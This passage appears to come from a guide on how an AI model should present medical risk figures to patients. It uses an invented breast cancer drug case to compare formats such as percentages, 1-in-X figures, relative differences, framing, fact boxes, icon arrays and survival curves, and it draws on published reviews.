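| "1 in 25 women who take the drug is alive because of it" | 4 ÷ 100 |

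The gap of 4 percentage points is the absolute difference. The 20% and the 5% are relative differences, which express the same gap as a share of the women who would die without the drug (20 in 100) and of those who would live (80 in 100). The 25 is the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the absolute difference. Of 25 women who take the drug, 20 would have been alive anyway, 4 die despite it and 1 is alive because of it.

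Someone who wanted to sell the drug could tell the patient, "It cuts your risk of dying by a fifth, and 97% of women have no serious complication." Someone who distrusted it could say, "For 24 women out of 25 it makes no difference to whether they are alive in ten years, and 3 in 100 have a serious complication." The figures in both statements are correct, but the first gives the benefit as a relative difference and the harm as an absolute chance. A patient who compares 20% with 3% will think the benefit is nearly seven times as common as the harm, when in every 100 women 4 benefit and 3 have a serious complication.

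### One chance on its own

An assistant could report a patient's risk of serious complications as "3 in 100", "3%" or "1 in 33". Ancker and colleagues counted 22 findings on the 1-in-X format. In 16 of them, people thought a chance was larger or worried about it more when it was written as 1 in X than in another format. The other 6 showed no effect, and the reviewers graded the evidence as strong. According to Bonner and colleagues, the effect is small but consistent, and no more common among people with low numeracy, so an assistant can't avoid it by using the format only with patients who are good with numbers.

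Older research sometimes found the opposite of the 1-in-X effect. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarises a 2007 review by Lipkus, in which a chance written with small numbers, such as 1 in 10, seemed less likely than the same chance written with larger ones, such as 10 in 100. This could happen if readers looked mainly at the top number. But Ancker and colleagues found that studies comparing larger and smaller denominators gave inconsistent results, so the 1-in-X effect has much better support.

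The format also makes comparisons awkward, because a larger second number means a smaller chance, and many percentages don't convert neatly. The patient's chance of dying within ten years is 1 in 5 without the drug and 1 in 6.25 with it. An assistant that rounded the second figure to "1 in 6" would understate the benefit as 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.

The choice between percentages and frequencies out of 100 matters less. In the five findings that compared them directly, neither made a chance seem significantly larger, and Ancker and colleagues graded this evidence as strong too. A sixth finding showed a difference, but the frequencies were in running text and the percentages in a table, so the layout may explain the result. Bonner and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which frequencies seemed larger than percentages, mainly to less numerate people. They also cite evidence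 that people find percentages below 1% hard to understand, so "1 in 1,000" is probably clearer than "0.1%".

Readers should check this review's summary tables against its text, because the tables contain errors. One example compares "1 in 10" with "1%" instead of "10%". The row on percentages and frequencies concludes that percentages and the 1-in-X format feel alike, but the studies behind it compared percentages with counts out of 100. A developer who gave an assistant only the table would teach it the opposite of the finding in the row above.

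Witteman and colleagues found that people remembered a chance of cancer best as a whole number, and that recall fell with each extra digit, up to three. They also found that extra digits made the chance seem larger, and that people trusted percentages most with one decimal place or none. Each of these results comes from one good study, so the evidence is weak, but all of them are reasons to use fewer decimals than the "35.04%" that the British IVF tool shows its users.

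### Comparing two chances

A patient's decision may depend on the difference between two figures, such as 80 and 84. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that people calculate differences more accurately from frequencies out of 100 or 1,000 than from percentages or 1-in-X figures. Four good studies showed this, while one small study found that frequencies and percentages worked equally well. For example, people can work out the difference between 25 in 100 and 5 in 100 more easily than the difference between 1 in 4 and 1 in 20.

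In a large study by Woloshin and Schwartz, people answered questions about differences better when a table of drug facts showed only percentages than when it showed frequencies or both. Benda and colleagues graded this evidence as weak because it comes from a single study, but it is a good reason not to write "84%, or 84 in 100, or 21 in 25". If the assistant restates a figure in another format, it should do so only once.

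Frequencies are not always better for calculation either, and the best format seems to depend on the type of calculation. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports conflicting results for calculations with single chances rather than differences. Three findings favoured percentages and several others showed no effect. In one paper, by Cuite and colleagues, frequencies worked better in one experiment and percentages in two others.

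The reviewers advise doing the arithmetic for the reader. A leaflet can't always do this, because its readers start from different chances and want different comparisons. An assistant can subtract 80 from 84 for a particular patient and tell her the difference is 4. It then matters much less whether she finds percentages or frequencies easier to subtract.

An assistant should give every figure the same denominator, even when it does the arithmetic for the patient. Four findings showed that people calculate more accurately when denominators match, and Ancker and colleagues graded this evidence as strong. The assistant shouldn't, for example, say that 84 in 100 women are alive and that 1 in 33 has a complication. If the drug also had a rare side effect that affected 2 in 1,000 women, the assistant could put every figure out of 1,000: 800 and 840 alive, 30 with a serious complication and 2 with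 the rare side effect. Bonner and colleagues note that people understand and remember small denominators such as 100 better than large ones such as 10,000, so the assistant should use the smallest round number that avoids decimals.

An assistant can also state a difference as a starting figure plus the change, as in "80 are alive without the drug, and 4 more with it". *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on side effects in which this wording lowered concern. People worried less about "3 more" on top of 10 in 100 than about 13 in 100 compared with 10 in 100. People who worry less don't necessarily understand the risk better, so an assistant that uses this wording for harms should also use it for benefits.

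However, the assistant doesn't know how often the patient's complications occur without the drug. Three of 100 women who take the drug have a serious complication, but if 1 in 100 would have one anyway, the drug adds only 2. The assistant should look for the rate without the drug in the drug's trial. If it can't find that rate, it should explain that the 3 may include complications the drug did not cause.

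### Relative differences

A patient who reads that a drug "cuts deaths by 20%" may think it saves 20 women in 100, when it really saves 4. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* shows that even professionals make this mistake. Its imaginary patients had a 4 in 100 chance of losing several teeth, which one treatment cut by 25% and another by 50%. The treatments would spare 1 and 2 patients in 100. Many of the dentists who read the relative figures ignored the starting chance and thought that 25 and 50 patients would benefit. Dentists who read absolute numbers did slightly better, but most of them still got the benefit wrong.

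Relative differences also make treatments more attractive. In 14 of the 17 findings that Benda and colleagues reviewed, people were more willing to accept a treatment when they read its relative effect than when they read the chances before and after treatment or the difference between them. The reviewers graded this evidence as strong, and gave the same grade to the evidence, from only two findings, that relative figures make a treatment seem more effective. Doctors are also more inclined to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as lowering it from 2% to 1%, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, although both descriptions could apply to the same drug.

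*Communicating effectiveness of intervention for chronic diseases* (Stovring, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 1,169 people aged 40 to 59 in Odense, Denmark. Participants read about a treatment's effect as an absolute difference, a relative difference, a number needed to treat or extra time without a heart attack, and decided whether they would accept the treatment. More people accepted when they read the relative difference, and fewer when they read the number needed to treat. Participants then saw all four formats together with a picture and decided again. Developers could test an assistant the same way, because if people change their choice after seeing the other formats, the first one probably misled them. In another trial by Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, though, people were about equally willing to accept treatment whichever format they read.

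The relative difference hides how much the patient has to gain, since the same 20% can describe very different benefits:

| Deaths per 100 without the drug | Deaths per 100 with it | Extra survivors per 100 | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 500 |

An assistant may well need the relative figure to calculate the absolute one. Relative effects are on average more consistent than absolute effects, so if a trial found 20% fewer deaths among women at high risk, the best estimate for a woman at lower risk is often her own starting risk of death reduced by 20%. The assistant can do this calculation and tell the patient only the absolute figure.

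Relative figures may make one task easier. Sheridan and colleagues found that people were better at picking the more effective of several treatments from relative differences than from absolute differences or numbers needed to treat. The evidence is weak, and the advantage is easy to explain, because the reader only has to choose the bigger percentage. Doing so doesn't tell them whether any of the treatments is worth taking.

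Careless use of "per cent" can make relative and absolute differences indistinguishable. Benda and colleagues give "a 30% reduction" as an example of a relative difference and a fall from 40% to 10% as an example of a pair of percentages. A reader would naturally take these to be the same effect, but the fall is a relative reduction of 75% and an absolute reduction of 30 percentage points. For the invented patient, "survival goes up by 4%" could mean a rise from 80% to 84% or to 83.2%. Saying "4 more women in 100" avoids the ambiguity.

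### The number needed to treat

Doctors often use the number needed to treat because it shows how much effort a benefit takes. A clinic that gives the drug to 25 women can expect one more of them to be alive in ten years. But a patient is deciding only for herself, and "25" is a strange answer to how much the drug would help her. A larger number also means a smaller benefit, the reverse of most scores.

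Presenting a benefit as a number needed to treat makes treatments less appealing. In six of the seven findings that Benda and colleagues reviewed in Part 2, people were less willing to act on a number needed to treat than on most other formats, and the reviewers graded the evidence as strong. A patient could decline a worthwhile drug because "25 people have to take it" sounds like a lot of trouble for one success. There is also a little evidence that people understand the format poorly. In one finding from Part 1, participants made fewer correct calculations when they were given a number needed to treat, alone or with other figures.

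*Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* describes a study in which 80% of participants agreed that a medicine was beneficial, whatever number needed to treat they read. A figure that can change without changing people's opinions gives them little information. Some of those who disagreed had misread it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* suggests that using the number needed to treat may even raise the perceived effect of a treatment, which conflicts with the results on willingness to act. Either way, an assistant needs this number only to explain it to a patient who found it elsewhere.

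"1 in 25" is the same figure in a friendlier form. It describes a person's chance of benefiting, but it has the drawbacks of the 1-in-X format and leaves out the starting chance. A patient could take it to mean that only 1 woman in 25 survives.

### Natural frequencies and test results

People often advise doctors to use "natural frequencies", and much of the enthusiasm for writing "X in 100" comes from research on them. But the term refers only to linked counts from one group of people, which help with the notoriously difficult problem of working out how likely someone with a positive test is to have the disease.

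Suppose that 2% of women have a recurrence of their cancer, that a blood test detects 90% of recurrences, and that it gives a false alarm in 5% of women without one. Many people would guess that a woman with a positive test has about a 90% chance of a recurrence. The correct calculation is

P(recurrence | positive) = (0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 27%

The same problem is much easier with natural frequencies. Of 1,000 women, 20 have a recurrence, and 18 of those test positive. Of the other 980, 49 test positive. So 18 of the 67 women who test positive have a recurrence, or about 27 in 100. The counts already reflect how rare recurrence is, so the reader doesn't have to multiply by it.

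*Communicating study results to our patients* cites a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 1 of 24 physicians answered a clinical problem correctly when given probabilities, and 16 of 24 did when given natural frequencies. An assistant that explains a test result should use natural frequencies.

The physicians did better because the counts removed a difficult calculation. A single survival chance requires no such calculation, so this finding doesn't show that "84 in 100" is better than "84%". The rule about matching denominators also doesn't work for natural frequencies. The example uses 18 of 20 and 49 of 980, and converting these to 90 in 100 and 5 in 100 would lose the information that makes them useful. The rule suits a patient who is comparing two treatments, not one who is interpreting a test. For this reason, Ancker and colleagues limit the term "natural frequencies" to linked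 counts, and find that doing so resolves apparent contradictions between results.

### Survival or death

An assistant can describe the patient's chance with the drug by the good outcome, "84 of 100 women are alive" (the gain frame), or by the bad outcome, "16 of 100 have died" (the loss frame). The two statements are equivalent, but the choice of frame affects how likely the event seems and what people decide.

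Framing has the clearest effect on perceived likelihood for good events, such as a treatment working. In all 11 findings on good events that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people thought success was more likely when they read the chance of success than when they read the chance of failure. For bad events, such as death or a side effect, reading the chance of the event rather than the chance of avoiding it made the event seem more likely in four of eight findings and made no difference in the other four. The reviewers graded the evidence as strong for good events and moderate for bad ones.

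The effect on choice depends on what the figure describes:

| What the assistant describes | Frame that makes the treatment more attractive | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome with the treatment | Gain: "84 of 100 are alive" | Strong |
| Chance of a harm from the treatment | Gain: "97 of 100 have no serious complication" | Strong |
| Change the treatment makes | Loss: "deaths fall from 20 to 16 in 100" | Strong |

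The last row seems to contradict the first. People favour a therapy more when they read that 90% of patients survive than when they read that 10% die, but they also favour one more when it is said to cut deaths from 10% to 5% than when it is said to raise survival from 90% to 95%. One plausible explanation is that readers judge a change against its starting point. Going from 10% to 5% halves the deaths, while going from 90% to 95% increases the number of survivors by only about a twentieth. On this account, the loss frame makes the therapy more attractive because it makes people think of the relative difference. For the invented patient, a drop from 20 deaths to 16 likewise looks bigger than a rise from 80 survivors to 84.

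The grades for benefits are rather generous. In the first and last rows, only two of three findings showed the effect, which falls short of the large majority that the reviewers' definition of "strong" requires. The direction of these effects is believable, but their size in real decisions is uncertain. Most of the evidence is about what people intended to do, and there was too little on actual behaviour to draw a conclusion.

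Framing can also affect whether a patient chooses a certain outcome or a gamble. Ancker and colleagues illustrate this with 600 people in danger. Option A saves 200 of them for certain, while option B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to prefer A. When the same options are described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people die under A and there is a one-third chance that nobody dies under B, more people choose B. There is moderate evidence that loss frames make people more likely to choose gambles.

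Part 2 of the review by Benda and colleagues gives an example that seems to show the opposite result. The choice is between radiation, after which everyone lives about a year, and surgery, which 20% of patients survive to live five more years on average. Average survival is one year for both. Surgery is more attractive when people read that 20% survive it than when they read that 80% die. The difference is that the 600-people problem rewords both options, while this one rewords only the surgery. In a real consultation, an assistant could easily describe one treatment by its survivors and the other by its deaths by accident. Using the same frame for every option avoids this.

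The usual remedy for framing effects is to give both frames, as in "84 are alive and 16 have died", so that patients don't have to do the subtraction. In a trial by Perneger and Agoritsas, people chose the better treatment more often when they saw the share who died, or both shares with the relative reduction, than when they saw only the share who survived. An assistant that mentions only survival may therefore make the better treatment harder to recognise.

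The trial doesn't show that the two frames cancel each other out, and giving both has the drawback of doubling the numbers on the screen. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues showed people pictures of breast cancer treatment results that highlighted either survival alone or both survival and deaths. People who saw survival alone understood or remembered the figures better in one experiment, but when the researchers repeated it, they found no significant difference in recall. Giving both frames is probably worthwhile for the main outcome, but not for every minor side effect.

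Asking patients which frame they like is unlikely to help, since there is moderate evidence that people have no preference between them. A developer also can't leave the choice to the language model, which may copy the frame in the patient's question. If one woman asks, "Will I survive?" and another asks, "Am I going to die?", both should get both numbers. (Whether a machine may ever pick the more persuasive frame is a question about its duties.)

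### Fact boxes

When a patient has several outcomes to consider, an assistant can put them in a fact box, a small table with a row for each outcome and a column for each option.

| Of 100 women, within ten years | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at the end | 80 | 84 |
| Died | 20 | 16 |
| Had a serious complication | not known | 3 |

A fact box gives every outcome the same denominator and time horizon, and a missing figure leaves an empty cell that is hard to overlook. Bonner and colleagues recommend the format because it has improved understanding and decisions in studies. In a trial by Brick and colleagues, people found specific figures more easily and did better at calculations with a fact box than with the same information in sentences.

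The gains are modest and may not last. When Brick and colleagues tested people a month later, they remembered too little from either format for the reviewers to compare the two. Tait and colleagues compared tables with text in two studies of parents reading about medical research. Tables helped in one study, but the other found no significant difference. Even where formats differ in the short term, the difference may matter less than whether the patient can find the information again. If a patient asks an assistant again a month later, it should give her the same figures in the same format, unless the evidence has changed, in which case it should explain why the figures are different.

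### The decision-aid standards and the evidence

The paper by Bonner and colleagues is half of the 2021 advice on presenting probabilities from the decision-aid collaboration IPDAS. Nine experts chose the topics, divided them up and reviewed the research they knew best. This isn't a systematic search, and they describe it openly as an expert review. Their main recommendations on numbers are:

- use frequencies or percentages over a stated period, with the same format, denominator and time frame for every option and outcome
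- name the reference class
- avoid the 1-in-X format
- do the arithmetic for the reader
- test the format on the people who will use it.

In 2025, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues compared all 35 recommendations in the two IPDAS papers with the 1,119 findings of the systematic review. The findings strongly supported avoiding 1-in-X figures and using matching denominators, and they also supported the concerns about relative differences and framing. They gave weaker support for adding labels or context to a number. The IPDAS and review teams both thought that interactive formats and ways of showing uncertainty needed more research. None of the findings contradicted a recommendation.

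This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Zikmund-Fisher co-wrote the 2021 papers and led the 2025 comparison, and both draw on much the same experiments. The two also don't agree about everything. Bonner and colleagues write in the body of their 2021 paper that a single number, such as a percentage, works better than a frequency for comparing two chances, although their key recommendations accept either format. The systematic review found strong evidence that frequencies make differences easier to calculate. Both may be right, since the tasks differ, and an assistant that does the subtraction avoids most of the problem.

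The evidence supports firm rules against using 1-in-X figures, reporting a relative difference on its own, and changing denominators. The choice between "84%" and "84 in 100" is closer to a matter of taste, but an assistant should use the same format for the whole conversation.

### Wording for the invented patient

If the patient wants figures about the drug, the assistant could write:

"Of 100 women of your age and stage who have had this operation and don't take the drug, 80 are alive after ten years and 20 have died. Of 100 who take it, 84 are alive and 16 have died, so about 4 more women are alive. Over the same ten years, about 3 of 100 women who take the drug have a serious complication."

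"Of 100 women" makes it clear that the figure is a count of people. A percentage can do this too if it names the group, as in "84% of women like you", but "your chance is 84%" does not. In an example from Bonner and colleagues, a doctor tells a patient that an antidepressant carries a 30% to 50% chance of sexual problems, and she may think that something will go wrong in 30% of her own sexual encounters. "Your risk" encourages this kind of mistake because it leaves out the group. It also makes the estimate sound more specific to her than it is.

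The phrase "of your age and stage who have had this operation" gives the reference class, and "after ten years" gives the time horizon. Without them, a patient can't tell whether the figures apply to her or what period they cover.

The assistant gives both 80 and 84 so that the patient can see her starting chance, which a relative difference would not show. It then subtracts one from the other for her. It says "about" because the benefit is an estimate, and the word is less likely to confuse her than a decimal place.

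The phrase "16 deaths instead of 20" adds the loss frame. It comes second because the patient is more likely to have asked whether she will live, and the studies above don't show which frame should come first. The assistant should leave it out only if she has asked not to hear about deaths, as she might after choosing a general answer.

The complications have the same denominator and ten-year period, so she can compare 3 with 4 directly. They are also listed after the benefit. In an experiment by Ubel and colleagues, people who read about the benefits first were better at telling which side effects were more likely, though they also worried more about the side effects. Developers can choose either order but should use it for every patient and drug, because an assistant that varied the order could make one treatment look safer than another without changing any figures.

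## Icon arrays, bar charts and survival curves

The figures in the invented patient's message all describe the same 100 women, and she has to keep that group in mind to understand them. An icon array shows her the group. Several seemingly minor choices in drawing the array change how large the drug's benefit looks.

### Building the grid

The assistant draws 100 figures in ten rows of ten and colours them from the bottom up. The first eight rows are dark blue, for the 80 women who are alive after ten years whether or not they take the drug. The next 4 figures are yellow, for the women who are alive because of the drug, and the last 16 are pale grey, for the women who die either way. The blue figures show the patient her chance of survival without the drug, the blue and yellow together show her chance with it, and the yellow show the benefit. A title gives the reference class and time horizon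 ("100 women of your age and stage, ten years after surgery"), and a key gives the count for each colour.

The yellow figures represent the net gain in survivors, which is all a trial can find by comparing two groups. There would be 84 survivors with the drug and 80 without it whether the drug saved 4 women in 100, or saved 5 and killed 1 who would otherwise have lived. "4 more women alive with the drug" is therefore a safer label than "4 women saved".

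The 3 serious complications need a second grid of the same size, with 3 coloured figures and 97 grey ones. They can't go on the first grid because nobody knows whether they would happen to women who survive or to women who die, and colouring particular figures would invent that information. Using a separate grid has little downside. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a chance seems equally large whether it has its own grid or shares one with other outcomes. In two experiments by McDowell and colleagues, people were also better at spotting the option with the higher chance when each outcome had its own grid.

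Human figures are better than plain blocks in icon arrays because they help people remember the numbers. People remembered more accurately with human figures in two good experiments, which Ancker and colleagues graded as strong evidence. The shape of the icons doesn't change how large a chance seems.

The coloured figures should also be grouped together. There is moderate evidence that people find it harder to tell which of two grids shows the higher chance when the figures are scattered, although scattering might seem a good way to show that the complication could happen to anyone. Filling whole rows also helps. Kandel, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons*, filled their grids from the bottom row up because earlier research had found that people estimate chances more accurately from rows than from random or central arrangements.

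### Why the unaffected women belong in the picture

Drawing only the 4 women who benefit saves space on a small screen, but it may make the treatment seem more effective. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that people think a treatment does more when a picture shows only those affected than when it shows the whole group. They also found strong evidence that such pictures make people more willing to act.

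A picture of only those affected also makes a single chance look larger. Ancker and colleagues graded this evidence as strong, which seems generous because only five of the ten findings showed the effect. The other five were less credible, though, and some measured worry rather than how large the chance seemed. In two experiments by Stone and colleagues, people were worse at answering questions about the chance when the number came with a row of icons showing those affected.

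This is probably because 3 icons on their own give the reader nothing to compare them with. Showing the 97 women without a complication makes 3 in 100 look small. A designer could therefore sway patients by drawing only the complications, which would exaggerate the harm, or only the extra survivors, which would exaggerate the benefit.

Bar charts can mislead in the same way if the scale doesn't start at zero. On a scale that starts at 78, the bar for 84 survivors is three times as tall as the bar for 80, although survival is only a twentieth higher. The scale should run from 0 to 100.

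### What a picture adds to the numbers

People work out the difference between two chances more accurately when an icon array or bar chart accompanies the numbers. Benda and colleagues graded this evidence as strong, but all three findings come from one research team, and the benefit may be largest among, or even limited to, people who already read graphs well. An assistant that tells a patient "4 more women are alive" has already calculated the difference, so she needs the graphic less than a leaflet reader would.

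The picture should accompany the number, not replace it. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that adding a full icon array to a count such as "3 in 100" does not change how large the chance seems to people. A full icon array on its own tends to make a chance seem smaller than the number does, so a patient who saw only the array for complications might take them too lightly.

Even an accurate picture can affect a decision. There is moderate evidence that people are more willing to act on a treatment's effect when they see it as a pair of full icon arrays than when they read the numbers, while bar charts don't seem to have this effect. This is another reason for the assistant to show harms graphically whenever it shows benefits that way.

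Icon arrays can also worry some readers more. Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018), in *Too Worried to Judge*, gave 143 psychology students in Barcelona information about breast cancer screening and high blood pressure, either as icon arrays or as written counts. The students who saw icon arrays found the information easier. They were also better at noticing that the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram (3 in 15) differed from the chance of high blood pressure on a salty diet (12 in 36).

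Among students who saw icon arrays, however, those with low numeracy found the breast cancer information more worrying than those with high numeracy did (5.8 versus 4.8 on an eight-point scale). Among students who read the counts, the two groups were equally worried. This pattern is statistically borderline, and the students were thinking about a friend or relative, not themselves. Still, an assistant shouldn't assume that a picture will be less worrying for someone who struggles with numbers. The format made no difference to how strongly students recommended a mammogram.

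### Icon arrays against bar charts

Benda and colleagues report that people comparing two chances tend to prefer bar charts to icon arrays, and labeled graphics to unlabeled ones. This preference doesn't show that they understand bar charts better, and two findings in the same review project suggest that people calculate differences about equally well from either format. Moderate evidence also suggests that a chance looks larger in a bar chart than in an icon array.

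Kandel and colleagues compared the two directly. They work with clinicians who advise people with BRCA mutations, which greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Their first experiment tested how well people judge a difference by eye. They report recruiting 361 adults online in the United States and Canada, though their reported group sizes add up to 372. They analysed answers from 341.

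Each person saw 60 graphics for two seconds each, half of them icon arrays and half bar charts, and estimated the difference between two values from 0 to 100. The only number on the scale was the 100 at the top. Some people saw two plain charts side by side. Others saw a single chart with the difference in yellow, or two charts side by side with the difference in yellow on one of them. Of the people who saw two charts with yellow on one, one group compared the charts and another estimated the size of the yellow part. The table gives the average error in points.

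| Task | Layout | Icon arrays | Bar charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two charts | Side by side, plain | 5.05 | 5.39 |
| Compare two charts | Side by side, difference in yellow | 3.45 | 4.75 |
| Estimate the yellow part | Side by side, difference in yellow | 2.87 | 4.79 |
| Estimate the yellow part | Single chart, difference in yellow | 4.03 | 6.07 |

People made smaller errors with icon arrays in every layout, and highlighting the difference on a pair of charts worked best. With pairs without highlighting, people underestimated differences between 20 and 80 points by about 2 points on average.

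The drug's benefit for the invented patient is only 4 points. When people compared two charts whose values differed by less than 20 points or more than 80, their average error was 2.4 points with icon arrays and 3.6 with bar charts. Icon arrays probably do better because people can recognise a few figures or gaps at a glance. But an error of 2.4 points is still more than half of the drug's benefit. A patient who looks for longer and has the numbers beside the grid should do much better, which is a good reason to print them there.

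Participants also took a seven-question test of numeracy and graph reading, and the researchers treated scores of 5 or below as low literacy. Participants with low literacy made larger errors than the others, averaging 5.7 points versus 4.0 when comparing charts and 7.7 versus 3.5 when estimating the yellow part. Both groups were more accurate with icon arrays, although the researchers had expected bar charts to suit the low-literacy group better because they are simple and familiar.

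In the second experiment, 166 people compared two drugs in each of 50 rounds. They saw one chart per drug for three seconds, each showing how many cancer patients survived before and after treatment, and then answered the question "Which drug would you choose or recommend?" In about a fifth of the rounds the drugs were equally good. The two charts always differed in type, layout or both, so a preference for one design could show up as a preference for a drug.

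No design had an advantage when people picked the better drug, but the design mattered when they picked the worse one. Among people with high literacy, 61% of the wrong choices were for a drug shown in a bar chart. When the drugs were equal, this group chose the one in the bar chart 55% of the time. They also leaned towards layouts that showed the difference in yellow.

People with low literacy made a different mistake. In 42% of their wrong choices, they picked a drug shown in the plain side-by-side layout, compared with the third expected if layout had no effect. This is surprising because the first experiment found that people underestimate differences in that layout. When the drugs were equal, people with low literacy most often chose the layout with two charts and the difference in yellow (37%). So the layout that gives the most accurate estimates can still make a drug look better than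 an identical one, and designers can't infer people's choices from their estimates.

These percentages cover only wrong choices and ties, so they don't show how often each design misled people. The paper also gives the same three percentages in both situations for the layouts that highly literate people chose, which may be a copying error. Nobody saw both drugs in the same design, which is how a careful assistant would show them. The experiment is therefore better evidence against mixing designs than for any one design.

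Kandel and colleagues recommend placing icon arrays side by side and highlighting the difference. The invented patient's single grid of blue, yellow and grey figures is close to the layout with one highlighted chart, which people read less accurately. If there is enough room, an assistant could add a grid for women without the drug (80 blue, 20 grey) to the left of the patient's grid. On a phone, where two grids would have to be tiny or stacked, one clearly labelled grid may be the better compromise.

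### Survival curves

A grid shows only one moment, but the patient may want to know what happens before the tenth year. Doctors usually show this with a survival curve, often called a Kaplan-Meier curve. The horizontal axis shows time since treatment, and the vertical axis shows the share of the group still alive. The curve starts at 100% and can only fall or stay level. To find the chance of being alive at five years, the patient goes up from 5 on the horizontal axis to the curve, then across to the vertical axis.

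Her doctor would draw two survival curves, one for women who take the drug and one for women who don't. The vertical gap between the curves at any time is the benefit at that time. If the yearly risk of dying were constant in each group, the gap would be about 2 percentage points at five years and 4 at ten. The curves would show her that the benefit builds up slowly, which a ten-year figure can't do.

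People often find survival curves hard to use, and Silver, Broomell and colleagues (2019) point out that patients are unfamiliar with them. The researchers gave lay people prognoses that combined a death rate with a period of time, and asked how long a patient would survive. The length of the period affected the answers more than the chance of survival did. A woman who sees a curve that stops at ten years could therefore think she has about ten years to live, although 84 in 100 women who take the drug live longer than that.

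People also tend to see the same yearly risks as worse, and the difference between treatments as larger, when a survival graph covers 15 years instead of 5, because the curves fall further and separate more. An assistant should put the time period in the title and use the same time axis for every treatment. It should also mention when few patients remain at the right-hand end, where one death can cause a large drop.

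A developer can plot deaths instead of survivors, which produces a mortality curve that starts at zero and rises. Two findings provide strong evidence that people are better at picking the treatment with the highest survival at a given time from survival curves than from mortality curves. This is partly because the question matches the survival curve, where the treatment with the highest survival is the highest line. On a mortality curve, it is the lowest line.

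The evidence conflicts on whether patients read a single chance more accurately from survival curves or mortality curves. One good study reviewed by Ancker and colleagues favoured mortality curves, and a less credible one favoured survival curves. An assistant that has described the patient's outlook in terms of survival should draw survival curves, so that the picture matches the words.

Bar charts may be easier still to read. In a study by Dowen and colleagues, people were better at identifying the best and worst options from bar charts of the share of patients alive at several times than from survival curves. If a patient asks "what about sooner than ten years?", an assistant could show her bars for one, five and ten years, and the full curve if she wants it. An assistant that shows a curve can work through an example first, as Rakow, Wright and colleagues did with 88 adults in *Simple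 and multistate survival curves* before asking them to compare pairs of treatments.

### Animated and interactive displays

There is little reason to think that spinning a wheel or watching figures change colour one by one would help a patient, though a chatbot could easily offer either. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* found 181 studies of graphics for health probabilities, and only 24 of them tested animation or interaction.

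Some of these displays try to let people experience a chance instead of reading about it. Fraenkel and colleagues built an electronic spinner with a dial divided into improvement, no improvement and side effects, which participants could spin as often as they liked. People who used it remembered the chances less well than people who saw a number with a still icon array. In studies that compared the two, simulated experience did better than numbers alone, but a still picture might have helped just as much.

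Other researchers made the figures in an icon array move about, to show that nobody can predict who will get an illness. This did not change how large the risk seemed or improve people's answers to knowledge questions. In one study, people did worse with the moving version and preferred the still one. Highlighting groups of figures in sequence generally did not improve understanding either, though people in one study liked it better.

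People became worse at choosing the best treatment when Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues asked them to draw the graph themselves, though drawing it might be expected to make them think harder. The researchers called the display "cool but counterproductive". Movement may distract people from judging how large a chance is.

Displays that nobody has compared with a still image may work better, but until someone makes that comparison, a still image is the safer choice. A patient can also print it and take it to her appointment, and it doesn't need a fast connection to send.

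### Who draws the picture

People designed the graphics in these experiments or ordinary computer code drew them, so none of the experiments tests whether an AI system draws the right picture. Published tests of AI-drawn icon arrays are hard to find. The question matters because an assistant can produce an array in very different ways.

An image generator is not guaranteed to draw exactly 100 figures, and a language model that types out rows of symbols has a similar problem. Either could colour 6 women yellow instead of 4, add an eleventh row, or put the wrong colour in the key. Current models may well get the grid right most of the time, but a patient would probably not notice a mistake. Kandel and colleagues found errors of 2 to 3 points in estimates made at a glance, and showing 6 yellow figures instead of 4 would overstate the drug's benefit by half.

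A fixed drawing tool removes most of this risk. Kandel and colleagues made their graphics with a program that drew the figures from the values it was given. For the invented patient, the assistant would pass the tool the relayed numbers, 80 and 84, and the tool would draw 80 blue figures, 4 yellow and 16 grey. The developer can also fix the colours, grouping and scale from 0 to 100, and make the tool reject any request in which the parts don't add up to 100.

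The tool doesn't check whether the number is right. If the model swaps 16 and 84 when it fills in the request, the tool will draw a neat chart that greatly overstates the risk. It is safest for the tool to take its figures straight from the risk calculator, so the model never retypes them. A model that writes its own drawing code falls somewhere in between, because its loops should produce exact counts but it may still choose a cropped scale or leave out the unaffected women.

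A developer who wants to use free generation can measure how often it fails by requesting the same grid 300 times and counting the figures in each. If all 300 are right, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The developer should repeat the test after each model update and with other numbers of coloured figures, since a grid with 3 may be easier to draw than one with 84.

Designers need to decide in advance how the tool will show very small chances. A side effect that occurs in 2 of 1,000 women is too rare to show on a grid of 100 figures, and the tool shouldn't round it up to one figure, which would make it look five times as common. The tool could draw every grid with 1,000 figures, which is hard to read on a phone, or give the number without a picture.

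A voice assistant can't draw an icon array, but it can describe one ("Imagine 100 women. Eighty are alive either way, and four more are alive with the drug"), pause, and offer to send the picture to the patient's phone.

Blind patients often use screen readers, which read the contents of a screen aloud. If the grid consists of typed symbols, a patient may hear "woman" a hundred times, and if it is an image without a description, they may hear only "image". The drawing tool should write a text version from the same numbers, such as "Of 100 women who take the drug, 84 are alive after ten years: 80 who would be alive without it and 4 more. The other 16 have died." Kandel and colleagues chose a blue, a yellow and a grey that differ strongly in lightness, so that people with colour blindness could tell them apart. Labels on each group of figures would also help anyone who prints the page in black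 and white.

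## Giving reasons and comparisons with the number

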